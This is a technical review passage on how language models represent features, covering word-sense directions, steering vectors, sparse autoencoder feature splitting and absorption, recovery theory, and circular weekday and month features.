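Finance counts as a shared feature only if a direction found without "bank" also works for "bank". Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on two Llama models. They built 32 directions for contrasts such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each direction, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's activations from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences.

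Kozlowski and Boutyline then computed the dot products of these directions with vectors for 360 words and compared them with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8. Ten pairs of words were enough to find a direction that correlated with people's ratings of hundreds of words, which is hard to explain if each word has its own arrangement of meanings. However, they used one average vector per word and did not separate its senses.

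In 2024, Anthropic's researchers identified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to images of it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that a direction for bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to these inputs. To rule this out, Anthropic's researchers checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest responses. The corresponding check for a finance direction would be that "loan" and "wage" produce strong responses and "river" does not.

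Reuse may also depend on the training text. Lee and colleagues report that, in experiments by Jack Merullo and colleagues, a single linear map represented a relation, such as that between countries and their capitals, when its members often occurred together in the training data, but not when they rarely did. A model might therefore have a shared finance direction that works well for common words but poorly for rarer ones such as "escrow".

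### Testing a direction by intervention

In the "bank" example, adding $3R-3F$ to the embedding of "bank" in "She called the bank" moves it to the river cluster. If later layers use these features, the model should then predict other words as if the sentence were about a riverside, but the grammar should stay the same.

Kozlowski and Boutyline added their directions to the activations of a word and asked the model to choose between two opposites, such as "soft" and "hard", for that word. Pushing a word towards "beautiful" also changed how the model rated it on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. For instance, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" was also likely to make the model rate it as softer.

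The similarities were too large to be chance overlaps in a space with thousands of dimensions. The first three principal components explained over 45% of the variance of the 32 directions in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one. If the directions had been at right angles, three components would have explained about 9%. Feature directions in real models may therefore be much less independent than $F$, $R$ and $S$. But the method could also have mixed features. If words for beautiful things tend to suggest softness, the "beautiful" direction would already contain some of "soft", and the side effects would not show that the model's own directions overlap.

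Interventions also vary in how well they work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested them on 36 datasets of model behaviours, such as personality traits. The interventions worked more reliably when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the average of those differences. This supports a connection between the subspace and intervention ideas of Park and colleagues. But Braun also found that different prompts gave steering vectors with clearly different directions that worked about equally well, so a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique feature direction.

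The size of the change also matters. When Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the direction does at normal strengths.

### Mutually exclusive categories as corners

A signed direction suits a concept with two opposite values, but many concepts, such as "animal", have no obvious opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (workshop version 2024, conference version 2025), Park, Choe and colleagues represent "animal" by a vector with a definite length, and a set of mutually exclusive categories by one vector per category. The tips of these vectors are the corners of a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

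According to a 2024 poster by Park and colleagues on the same work, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, the vectors must form a simplex if the model can produce any combination of probabilities for the categories. Such a model could, for instance, give mammals 70%, birds 20% and fish 10% in one context and any other split elsewhere.

The probabilities of three categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, add up to one, so only two of them can vary freely. As in the equation for "queen" and "king", the odds between two categories depend on the dot product of the context vector with the difference between their vectors. If the three vectors lay on one line, so would their differences, and setting the odds of mammals against birds would also fix the odds of fish against either. Setting both odds independently takes a plane. In general, $k$ categories need $k-1$ dimensions.

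Park and colleagues did not study word senses, so applying their result here is an inference. Suppose "bank" has a third sense, as in "blood bank", with its own direction $B$ and a strength of 3. Ignoring grammar, the three centroids are $4W+3F$, $4W+3R$ and $4W+3B$. Each is 4.24 from the other two, so they form an equilateral triangle. The three senses have three feature directions, but the occurrences of "bank" lie in a plane, and no line between two senses describes them all.

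An occurrence that is partly financial and partly about rivers might then lie on the edge between the two corners. This fits a result from Coenen and colleagues. When they joined sentences that used a word in different senses, most occurrences moved only part of the way towards the other sense's centroid. A simplex is less suitable for related senses, because they are often not mutually exclusive. If someone tears up a newspaper because its editorial is annoying, "newspaper" refers to both an object and its content. Both features could then be present at full strength, which would put the occurrence outside the simplex rather than on an edge.

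Park and colleagues also propose a geometry for categories within categories. The vector from "animal" to "mammal" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal", so that a model can change which kind of animal a text is about without making the text less about animals. By analogy, the lender and its building could be two corners of a small simplex around the financial sense of "bank".

The experimental evidence for these shapes is disputed. The 2024 version reports a test on 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma model, and the 2025 version adds Meta's LLaMA-3. In response, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles and simplices arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. The objection is easy to verify for simplices, because three random points in 768 dimensions almost always form a triangle. Finding a simplex is therefore much weaker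 evidence than showing that its edges match those of other words.

Training can also produce a simplex without any shared properties. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes *neural collapse*, in which the examples of each category in a classification network converge on one corner of a simplex in the last layer. Later work extended this result to next-word prediction.

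### Clusters without shared directions

If a model assigned every sense of every word to a random location, its occurrences of "bank" would still form clusters that a linear probe could separate, and the centroids would form a simplex. Even an intervention that adds the difference between the two "bank" centroids to an occurrence could succeed, because it would move the occurrence from one location to the other, and later layers might have learned which sense each location represents.

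Such a model would fail when researchers apply one word's direction to another word. The vector from the river sense of "bank" to its financial sense and the corresponding vector for "deposit" would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. If both vectors were $3F-3R$, their similarity would be 1. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which makes larger similarities likely by chance. A fair comparison would therefore include unrelated pairs of senses, such as the animal and the sports equipment for "bat", and check whether the vectors for "bank" and "deposit" are more similar to each other than to the vectors for those pairs.

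## Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, 2023–2026

Comparing "bank" with "deposit" requires directions that the model shares between words, if it has any. Since 2023, researchers have mostly looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without labels. In a larger dictionary, several narrow directions often replace one broad direction. If this splitting continued far enough, the dictionary would become a list of clusters.

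### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation of $x$. Each unit of the SAE, or *latent*, has a reading vector $e_i$, a threshold term $c_i$ and an atom $d_i$. The encoder and decoder compute

$$z_i = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot x + c_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

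where $b$ is a fixed vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$|x-\hat x|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

averaged over many activations. The second term penalises the total strength, so most latents have strength zero on any one input. The atoms must have length one. Otherwise, the SAE could double every atom and halve every strength, which would reduce the penalty without changing $\hat x$.

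Yun and colleagues minimised nearly the same quantity for BERT as an SAE does, but their algorithm searched for the best feature strengths for each vector separately. An SAE computes them in a single step. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose the SAE, though it is the weaker method, partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a thorough search could recover features that the model cannot access.

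As a side effect, the penalty makes every strength slightly too small. If an atom at right angles to the others should have strength $s$, the minimum is at $s-\lambda/2$. Later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents instead of their total strength. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to the average over a batch of inputs, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a cut-off for each latent and penalises the number of latents above their cut-offs.

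### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations of these neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They found that larger dictionaries had more latents for what had looked like one feature, and they called this *feature splitting*.

The main example of feature splitting in "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) is base64, a code that writes computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 512 latents, a single latent responded to all base64 text. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded most strongly to base64 strings that encode readable text, which the researchers discovered after noticing its strong response to a string that decodes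 to six spaces.

The digit latent also affected the output differently, making another digit less likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Neighbouring digits usually share a token, so a single-digit token rarely comes before another digit.

Latents for mathematical prose split in a similar way. One latent in the smallest dictionary responded to "the" in mathematical text and promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning texts promoted "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". Some of the narrow latents corresponded to more than one broad latent, so the latents did not form a simple tree.

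Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has an idealised set of "true features", many of which form tight groups with similar directions. A small dictionary would represent each group with one atom, and a larger one would represent more of its members separately. On this account, splitting reveals detail already present in the model.

The third base64 latent supports the conjecture, since it is hard to see which features of ordinary text would combine to mean "base64 that encodes readable text". The other examples are more ambiguous. "The in machine learning" could be a separate feature or the sum of a direction for "the" and one for machine learning. Its distinctive predictions don't distinguish between these possibilities, because a direction in a one-layer model affects next-token scores almost linearly, so the sum of two directions would promote roughly the words that the two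 promote together.

### What an atom for each cluster saves

The four clusters for "bank" show why an SAE might prefer such sums. In that example, the directions for the word ($W$), finance ($F$), rivers ($R$) and being a subject ($S$) are at right angles, and "The bank raised its rates" gives the activation $4W+3F+2S$. With one atom for each direction, the SAE needs three latents with a total strength of $4+3+2=9$. If the cluster has an atom of its own, pointing straight at the activation, the SAE needs one latent with strength

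$$\sqrt{4^2+3^2+2^2}=5.39$$

As with the one-word atom for "left" in BERT's dictionary, both descriptions are exact but the second has a lower penalty, here by 40%. The length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths, so an atom that points directly at an activation never has a higher penalty than a combination of atoms.

Cluster atoms can require a larger dictionary than shared atoms. For "bank" alone, the dictionaries are the same size, with four atoms each. But suppose a model has 1,000 words and 10 independent features, each either on or off for any occurrence of a word. Each word then has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible clusters.

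| | Shared atoms | One atom per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the dictionary | 1,010 | 1,024,000 |
| Active latents per occurrence | 1 to 11, on average 6 if each feature is on half the time | 1 |
| Total strength for "The bank raised its rates" | 9 | 5.39 |

Sparsity favours one atom per cluster, but atoms are more likely to be shared between clusters when the dictionary is limited. A dictionary of intermediate size will probably contain both kinds of atom, with cluster atoms for the most common combinations.

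We can estimate when a cluster atom reduces the loss more than an atom for a missing feature would. With $\lambda=1$ and the strengths that minimize the loss, an atom for $4W+3F+2S$ reduces the loss by 3.1 each time this combination occurs. An atom for a feature of strength 3 that the dictionary lacks reduces it by 6.25 each time the feature occurs. The cluster atom is therefore the better choice if the combination is more than twice as common as the missing feature. As the dictionary grows, the features still missing become rarer, so more combinations meet this condition.

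Feature splitting has no natural stopping point. Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (2026) shows that when the dictionary is large enough, one of the best solutions gives every data point its own atom. Fewer atoms are enough if several points lie on the same ray from the fixed vector $b$, because one atom can then represent all of them at different strengths. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, and only four atoms were ever active, one for each arm.

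This limit is the one-atom coding that Arora and colleagues compared to clustering, with groups formed by angle. In the simplified example, splitting would end with four atoms for "bank". Real occurrences differ in many more ways, so splitting could continue past the senses to particular topics, phrases and eventually single sentences.

Splitting can therefore turn a dictionary of directions into a list of clusters while the model and its activations stay the same. Only the dictionary's size and the weight of the sparsity penalty change.

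### New information in larger dictionaries

Some latents in a larger dictionary are not the result of splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with *stitching*, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. If inserting a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and they called it a *novel* latent. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which was now counted twice, and they called the inserted latent a *reconstruction* latent.

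Testing every combination would have taken too much compute, so the researchers classified latents by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's squared error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 otherwise. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

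This fits one part of Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, that small dictionaries are incomplete. It doesn't show that the new latents are indivisible, because "make sure" might itself be a combination of directions that the smallest SAE had too few latents to represent.

Some reconstruction latents were close to several atoms in the smaller SAE, as would be expected if they were combinations of those atoms. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six atoms, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine atoms, one for each coloured shape, so that only one has to be active. The extra atoms add no new information about colours or shapes.

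### Taking the narrow latents apart

If the narrow atoms are sums, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues did this by training a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the atoms of the first instead of on the model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 atoms of a large GPT-2 SAE, and it rewrote each atom as a sum of about four *meta-latents* from a dictionary of 2,304.

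The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into a sports meta-latent, which it shared with other latents, and meta-latents for words beginning with R and references to Ireland. The latent for the Android operating system combined mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

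Leask and colleagues tested whether such lists are informative by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time in a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is slightly circular because GPT-4o-mini had written each meta-latent's description after seeing all the latents that use it, including the one it later had to identify. But about 85 latents use each meta-latent on average, so no single latent can have influenced the description much.

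The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 atoms. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is better evidence than the word lists because the smaller SAE was trained on the model's activations, without using the larger SAE's atoms.

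However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms. That is far more than four shared atoms could explain if the 49,152 directions were random, but the unexplained 45% could include important parts. In the "bank" example, the direction $W$ accounts for 16 of the 29 units of squared length in $4W+3F+2S$, which is also 55%, so a decomposition that explains this much could recover the word and lose its sense entirely.

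The unexplained part of a latent could be error or something specific to that latent. A model has to distinguish Einstein from other famous German physicists, and the meta-latents listed for him might not be enough. The model could therefore build "Einstein" from shared directions plus one specific to him. The same might be true of "bank as lender".

Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of SAE yields *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible units, because small SAEs leave features out and large ones combine them. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size in advance, and that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

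### Broad latents with gaps

A broad latent can also remain in a larger dictionary but stop responding to some of the inputs it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *feature absorption*. They studied it using the first letter of a word, a feature whose correct value is always known. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, for which Google DeepMind had released hundreds of SAEs.

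In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 responds to words that start with S. It detects these words with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, activates instead. The model can still spell "short", and a linear probe still finds the first letter in the activation.

Latent 1085 also carries the missing information. Its atom has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 typically does on the words that activate it, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom, setting the latent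 to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from four known features, whose directions were at right angles in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and each of the others in 5%. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of both features' directions.

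The dictionary in this experiment had exactly as many atoms as there were features, so spare capacity cannot have caused the absorption. Independent features seem to avoid absorption when the dictionary has no extra atoms, but absorption can occur at any dictionary size when one feature always implies another.

Absorption also differs from harmless splitting. In another of the Gemma SAEs, one latent responded to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L", so the two together can serve as a detector for the letter. With absorption, the words that the broad latent misses are spread over an unknown number of latents for individual words, and the broad latent's strongest examples don't show that it misses any.

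Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs and SAEs for models from the Llama and Qwen families. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts a word only if the broad latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces them. The measure can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved information about the first letter to a later token.

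Absorption would be easy to misread in a study of word senses. Suppose an SAE has a finance latent that responds to "loan", "wage" and "deposit" but not to "bank", because a latent for "bank as lender" has absorbed it. If $W$ is the direction for the word "bank" and $F$ is the finance direction, the absorbing latent's decoder direction would be $(4W+3F)/5$, and at strength 5 it would supply the full $3F$. Someone who looked only at which latents were active would conclude that the model represents the financial sense of "bank" separately, although the model's activation for "bank" contains the same finance direction as its activations for the other three words.

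### Why the loss cannot keep a parent and its child

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in their artificial setting. Dorrell reaches a more general result about which dictionaries can be stable, whatever process generated the data. A dictionary is stable only if no small change to its atoms and strengths reduces the loss, and features in a strict hierarchy never satisfy this condition.

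A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the atom for a parent feature such as "dog" and $c$ the atom for a child such as "labrador", with an angle $\theta$ between them. Whenever the child is active, so is the parent. Now add a small amount of the parent's atom to the child's atom, and reduce the parent's strength to compensate:

$$(z_p-\varepsilon z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c+\varepsilon p) = z_p\,p + z_c\,c$$

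The reconstruction has not changed. The new child atom has a length of about $1+\varepsilon\cos\theta$, so once we rescale it to length one, the child's strength rises by $\varepsilon z_c\cos\theta$. The parent's strength has fallen by $\varepsilon z_c$. The total therefore falls by

$$\varepsilon z_c\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

which is a saving at any angle unless the two atoms are identical. Repeating the step moves more and more of the parent into the child's atom, until the parent's latent is silent whenever the child is present.

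If "labrador" could occur without "dog", the new child atom would add some "dog" to inputs where it doesn't belong. The parent's latent couldn't remove this error because its strength cannot be negative. This is why independent features can be stable.

Mutually exclusive features are also stable, at least if their atoms are orthogonal or each feature is absent from at least half of the inputs. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed produces mutually exclusive features. According to Dorrell, absorption does too, because the broad "dog" latent then represents only the dogs that no narrower latent covers.

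Dorrell checked an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found that none of about 14 million pairs of latents violated the condition on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent that responded to French loan words in English text was active on French Wikipedia whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The absence of parent and child latents on the training text therefore reflects what the loss permits and doesn't show that the model has no hierarchies.

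The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy it and still be wrong. Dorrell analyses ideal solutions for a penalty on total strength, without the restrictions that a real encoder imposes. The calculation above doesn't apply to SAEs that limit the number of active latents, because moving strength from one active latent to another doesn't change that number.

### The recovery principle

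In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend the idea that models have a definite set of features that SAEs can find. They assume the strong form of the direction claim, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ total atoms, and the atoms' strengths can be recovered from the sum. From this they derive a *recovery principle*. As an SAE grows, it should recover more of the true atoms, beginning with the most common, and keep those it has already found.

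More precisely, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. A common atom is safe once everything left out of the dictionary is rare enough in total, since errors on rare inputs can't outweigh the cost of distorting it.

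The theorem assumes that the SAE allows each input the same number of active latents, $K$, as the model really uses, and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that feature strengths vary over a whole range instead of taking a few fixed values, and that no feature is active only when another is. A separate theorem relaxes the last condition for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees that the SAE has a latent that is active when the parent is, and one for each child, but their directions may differ from the true ones.

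Peng and colleagues prove that, when strengths vary, no dictionary of any size can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents than the true atoms need. The theorem doesn't apply to the clusters for "bank", because the strengths there are always 4, 3 and 2, which puts all the occurrences on four rays. One latent per cluster can therefore describe "bank" exactly, although the shared directions need up to three.

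Suppose instead that the strength of finance varies from 1 to 5, depending on how financial the sentence is, so the activations range from $4W+F$ to $4W+5F$. An atom through the middle of this cluster, $(4W+3F)/5$, leaves a squared error of 2.56 at each end. Adding more atoms would reduce the error, but no finite number could eliminate it, whereas the two shared atoms reproduce every activation exactly. Whether clusters or directions give the better description therefore depends partly on how much features vary in strength. The strengths of some of BERT's factors did vary between examples, as Yun and colleagues found for strings of adjectives.

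### Testing whether features persist

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts for two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the Nvidia model had a match in every larger SAE. Two directions could match only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and each direction could have only one match in each of the other SAEs.

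This is far more stability than one would expect if broad latents always gave way to narrow ones, and more than the theorem guarantees. For instance, if the prevalence of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the guaranteed number. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and report that SAEs did much better in simulations.

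The threshold of 0.7 is low enough to miss some splitting. In the "bank" example, the direction for the word has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the atom $(4W+3F)/5$ and 0.74 with the atom for $4W+3F+2S$. A small SAE's latent for "bank" would therefore still count as persistent if a large SAE had only latents for the word's separate clusters.

Peng and colleagues also compared when latents are active, which is a stricter check in some cases. They found that 59.7% and 66.4% of the latents persisted when the required correlation was 0.7. For a rare feature that is either on or off, a narrow latent can pass this test if it covers half of the broad latent's inputs, but not if it covers only a third. For most latents, the result therefore rules out splitting into many equal parts, but does not rule out splitting in two.

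A comparison with k-means is more direct evidence on whether SAEs turn into lists of clusters. When Peng and colleagues increased the number of clusters in k-means, every cluster became smaller, because each point can belong to only one. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, but a longer tail of narrow ones. In the largest SAE for the Google model, the researchers found 114,762 pairs of parent and child latents, including pairs that form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

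They also trained SAEs on separate collections of text. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for the principal components of the same data. This only partly addresses the concern of Bolukbasi and colleagues that a direction may have a meaning only within one collection, since many directions had no match.

### Parents that vanish and return

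If the theory is right, a parent feature that disappears through splitting should come back in a still larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues use pets as an example. An SAE with one atom for pets learns a mixture that is active for all of them. With two atoms, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent is active for pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". They call the mixtures *molecules*.

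With fixed strengths, however, the third atom would not help, because the two molecules already reconstruct every dog and cat exactly. It helps only when the strength of "pet" varies independently of the others, as the theorem requires.

Peng and colleagues observed this sequence for inputs that begin with the letter "a". The table shows how often the broad "a" latent was active on inputs with four different beginnings.

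| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, narrower latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active in most of the missing cases. Their atoms contained some of the general "a" direction, just as the atom for "short" contained some of "starts with S". In the largest SAE, the broad latent and the narrow ones were active together.

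Peng and colleagues write the atoms of the smaller SAEs as sums of atoms from the largest SAE, treating the largest SAE's atoms as stand-ins for the true features. The largest SAE would look free of mixtures under this method even if it contained some, so the decomposition can't show that its atoms are indivisible. The return of the broad latent doesn't depend on treating those atoms as the true features.

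The SAEs also differed in how many latents they could use per input. Those with 512 to 4,096 latents could use 32, and the two largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit as the largest, the broad "a" latent no longer disappeared. They infer that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

### How a fixed budget changes the cost of "bank"

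A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but does not penalize their strength. If it may use three latents, the penalty for "The bank raised its rates" is no higher with three shared atoms than with one cluster atom. The cluster atom therefore loses the advantage it had in the earlier comparison, where it reduced the penalty from 9 to 5.39, but it still takes up a place in the dictionary that another feature could use.

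In the larger example, an occurrence has one word and at most ten features, so with a budget of 11, 1,010 shared atoms can describe every occurrence exactly. With a budget of six, only occurrences with up to five features would fit, which is about 62% of them if each feature is on half the time. The SAE could reduce its error on the rest by merging features that often occur together. With a budget of one, it would need a separate atom for each of the 1,024,000 combinations, the same number as in the list of clusters.

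A penalty on the total strength of active features, by contrast, rewards merging them even when an input has only two. Most results on splitting up to 2025 come from SAEs with such a penalty, including the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues and the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues. But a fixed budget doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs. Peng and colleagues would presumably attribute this to too small a budget.

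That reply is hard to test, because nobody knows how many features a model uses for an input. Peng and colleagues report that some mismatch with this number does little harm in simulations, but the true number might also differ between inputs. A sentence about a loan to buy a canoe probably involves more features than the word "yes". The recovery principle also covers only dictionaries smaller than the true number of features, so if an SAE has more latents than that, the extra ones could still split features.

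Some splitting may also occur whatever the budget, for example if a feature lies on a curve and many atoms, each a single direction, have to approximate it.

Peng and colleagues studied text-embedding models, which limits what their results imply for word senses. These models produce one vector for a whole text. An SAE for such a model can have a stable finance latent for passages about loans, but it never receives a separate vector for the word "bank" in those passages. Sense clusters consist of these word vectors, taken from the layers of a language model. Peng and colleagues name those layers as a natural next place to test the theory.

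## Features of several dimensions and regions with local directions, 2024–2026

An SAE gives each latent one direction, so it has to split a feature that needs a plane across several latents, which may look like ordinary feature splitting. Since 2024, researchers have proposed larger units of description, including planes, curves, and regions of activation space with their own directions, and a word sense could be any of these.

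### Weekdays and months on circles

Engels and colleagues looked for features that do not break down into one-dimensional ones. A two-dimensional feature is *reducible* if its coordinates are independent for some choice of axes, because it is then two separate features. It is also reducible if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. A circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius 1, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, so the coordinates depend on each other for any choice of axes. The circle is also not a mixture with a one-dimensional part, because a line contains at most two of its points.

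To find multidimensional features in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues grouped a sparse autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from each group, and scored how irreducible they were. The reconstructions from two of the high-scoring groups formed circles, one with the days of the week in calendar order and the other with the months of the year.

They then tested whether larger models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. When the researchers replaced only the part of an activation in the plane of the circle with the corresponding part for another day, the answer tended to change to match. In the earlier layers, this worked nearly as well as replacing the whole activation.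 The models therefore use the position on the circle for this task, which a plot alone could not have shown.

The circle is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not to the claim that activations are sums of fixed vectors. A weekday at angle $\theta$ contributes

$$r\cos\theta\,a_1 + r\sin\theta\,a_2$$

to the activation, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the same two vectors for every weekday. The rest of the activation is added to this as usual. What fails is the idea that distance along a line measures how much of the feature is present, since Thursday is not a larger amount of Monday.

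The weekdays also have individual directions. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are 51 degrees apart, so the dot product with the direction of Monday is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for its neighbours. A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday alone. One could describe the same points as seven clusters, seven overlapping directions or one circle. The circle is the best description for calendar arithmetic because it includes the order of the days. The model probably represents more about weekdays than this circle, since by the simplex result a model needs six dimensions to be able to give seven words any combination of probabilities.

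### How many atoms a curve needs

Suppose an SAE can use only one latent at a time to represent a point on a circle of radius 1. An atom that points at one place on the circle also reproduces nearby places, with an error equal to the sine of the angle between them. If the largest acceptable error is 0.1, each atom covers about 11.5 degrees and the circle needs 32 atoms. For an error of 0.01, it needs 315. With two active latents, three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart reproduce every point exactly.

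Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Let a feature of length $t$ occupy $d$ dimensions, let the SAE use at most $k$ latents for it, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable error. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of atoms must be at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

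where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. With one latent and two dimensions, the exponent is 1, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many atoms. With one latent and six dimensions, the exponent is 5 and the same improvement multiplies the bound by 100,000. For a fixed ratio of length to error, the power in the formula grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

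The theorem assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its $d$ dimensions. A thin curve that winds through six dimensions doesn't fill such a patch, so covering it takes far fewer atoms. The bound also no longer applies once $k$ reaches $d$. SAEs often allow 64 or more active latents per input, so they could usually use two for the weekday, although latents for other features count toward the same limit.

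An SAE with a penalty on total strength may split a feature of several dimensions even when it has enough latents, for the same reason that it favours an atom for each cluster of "bank". Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for a continuous feature spread evenly over a sphere. If perpendicular atoms already span the feature and the penalty is not too large, adding any other direction from the same subspace lowers the loss. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

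In an experiment with TopK SAEs on artificial activations with known features, researchers counted the atoms that supplied 90% of the contribution to each feature. When they halved the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from about 32 to 647, while the count for four-dimensional features stayed near eight. Reconstruction also became worse. A tight limit on active latents can therefore cause splitting even without a penalty on activation strength, starting with the features that have the most dimensions.

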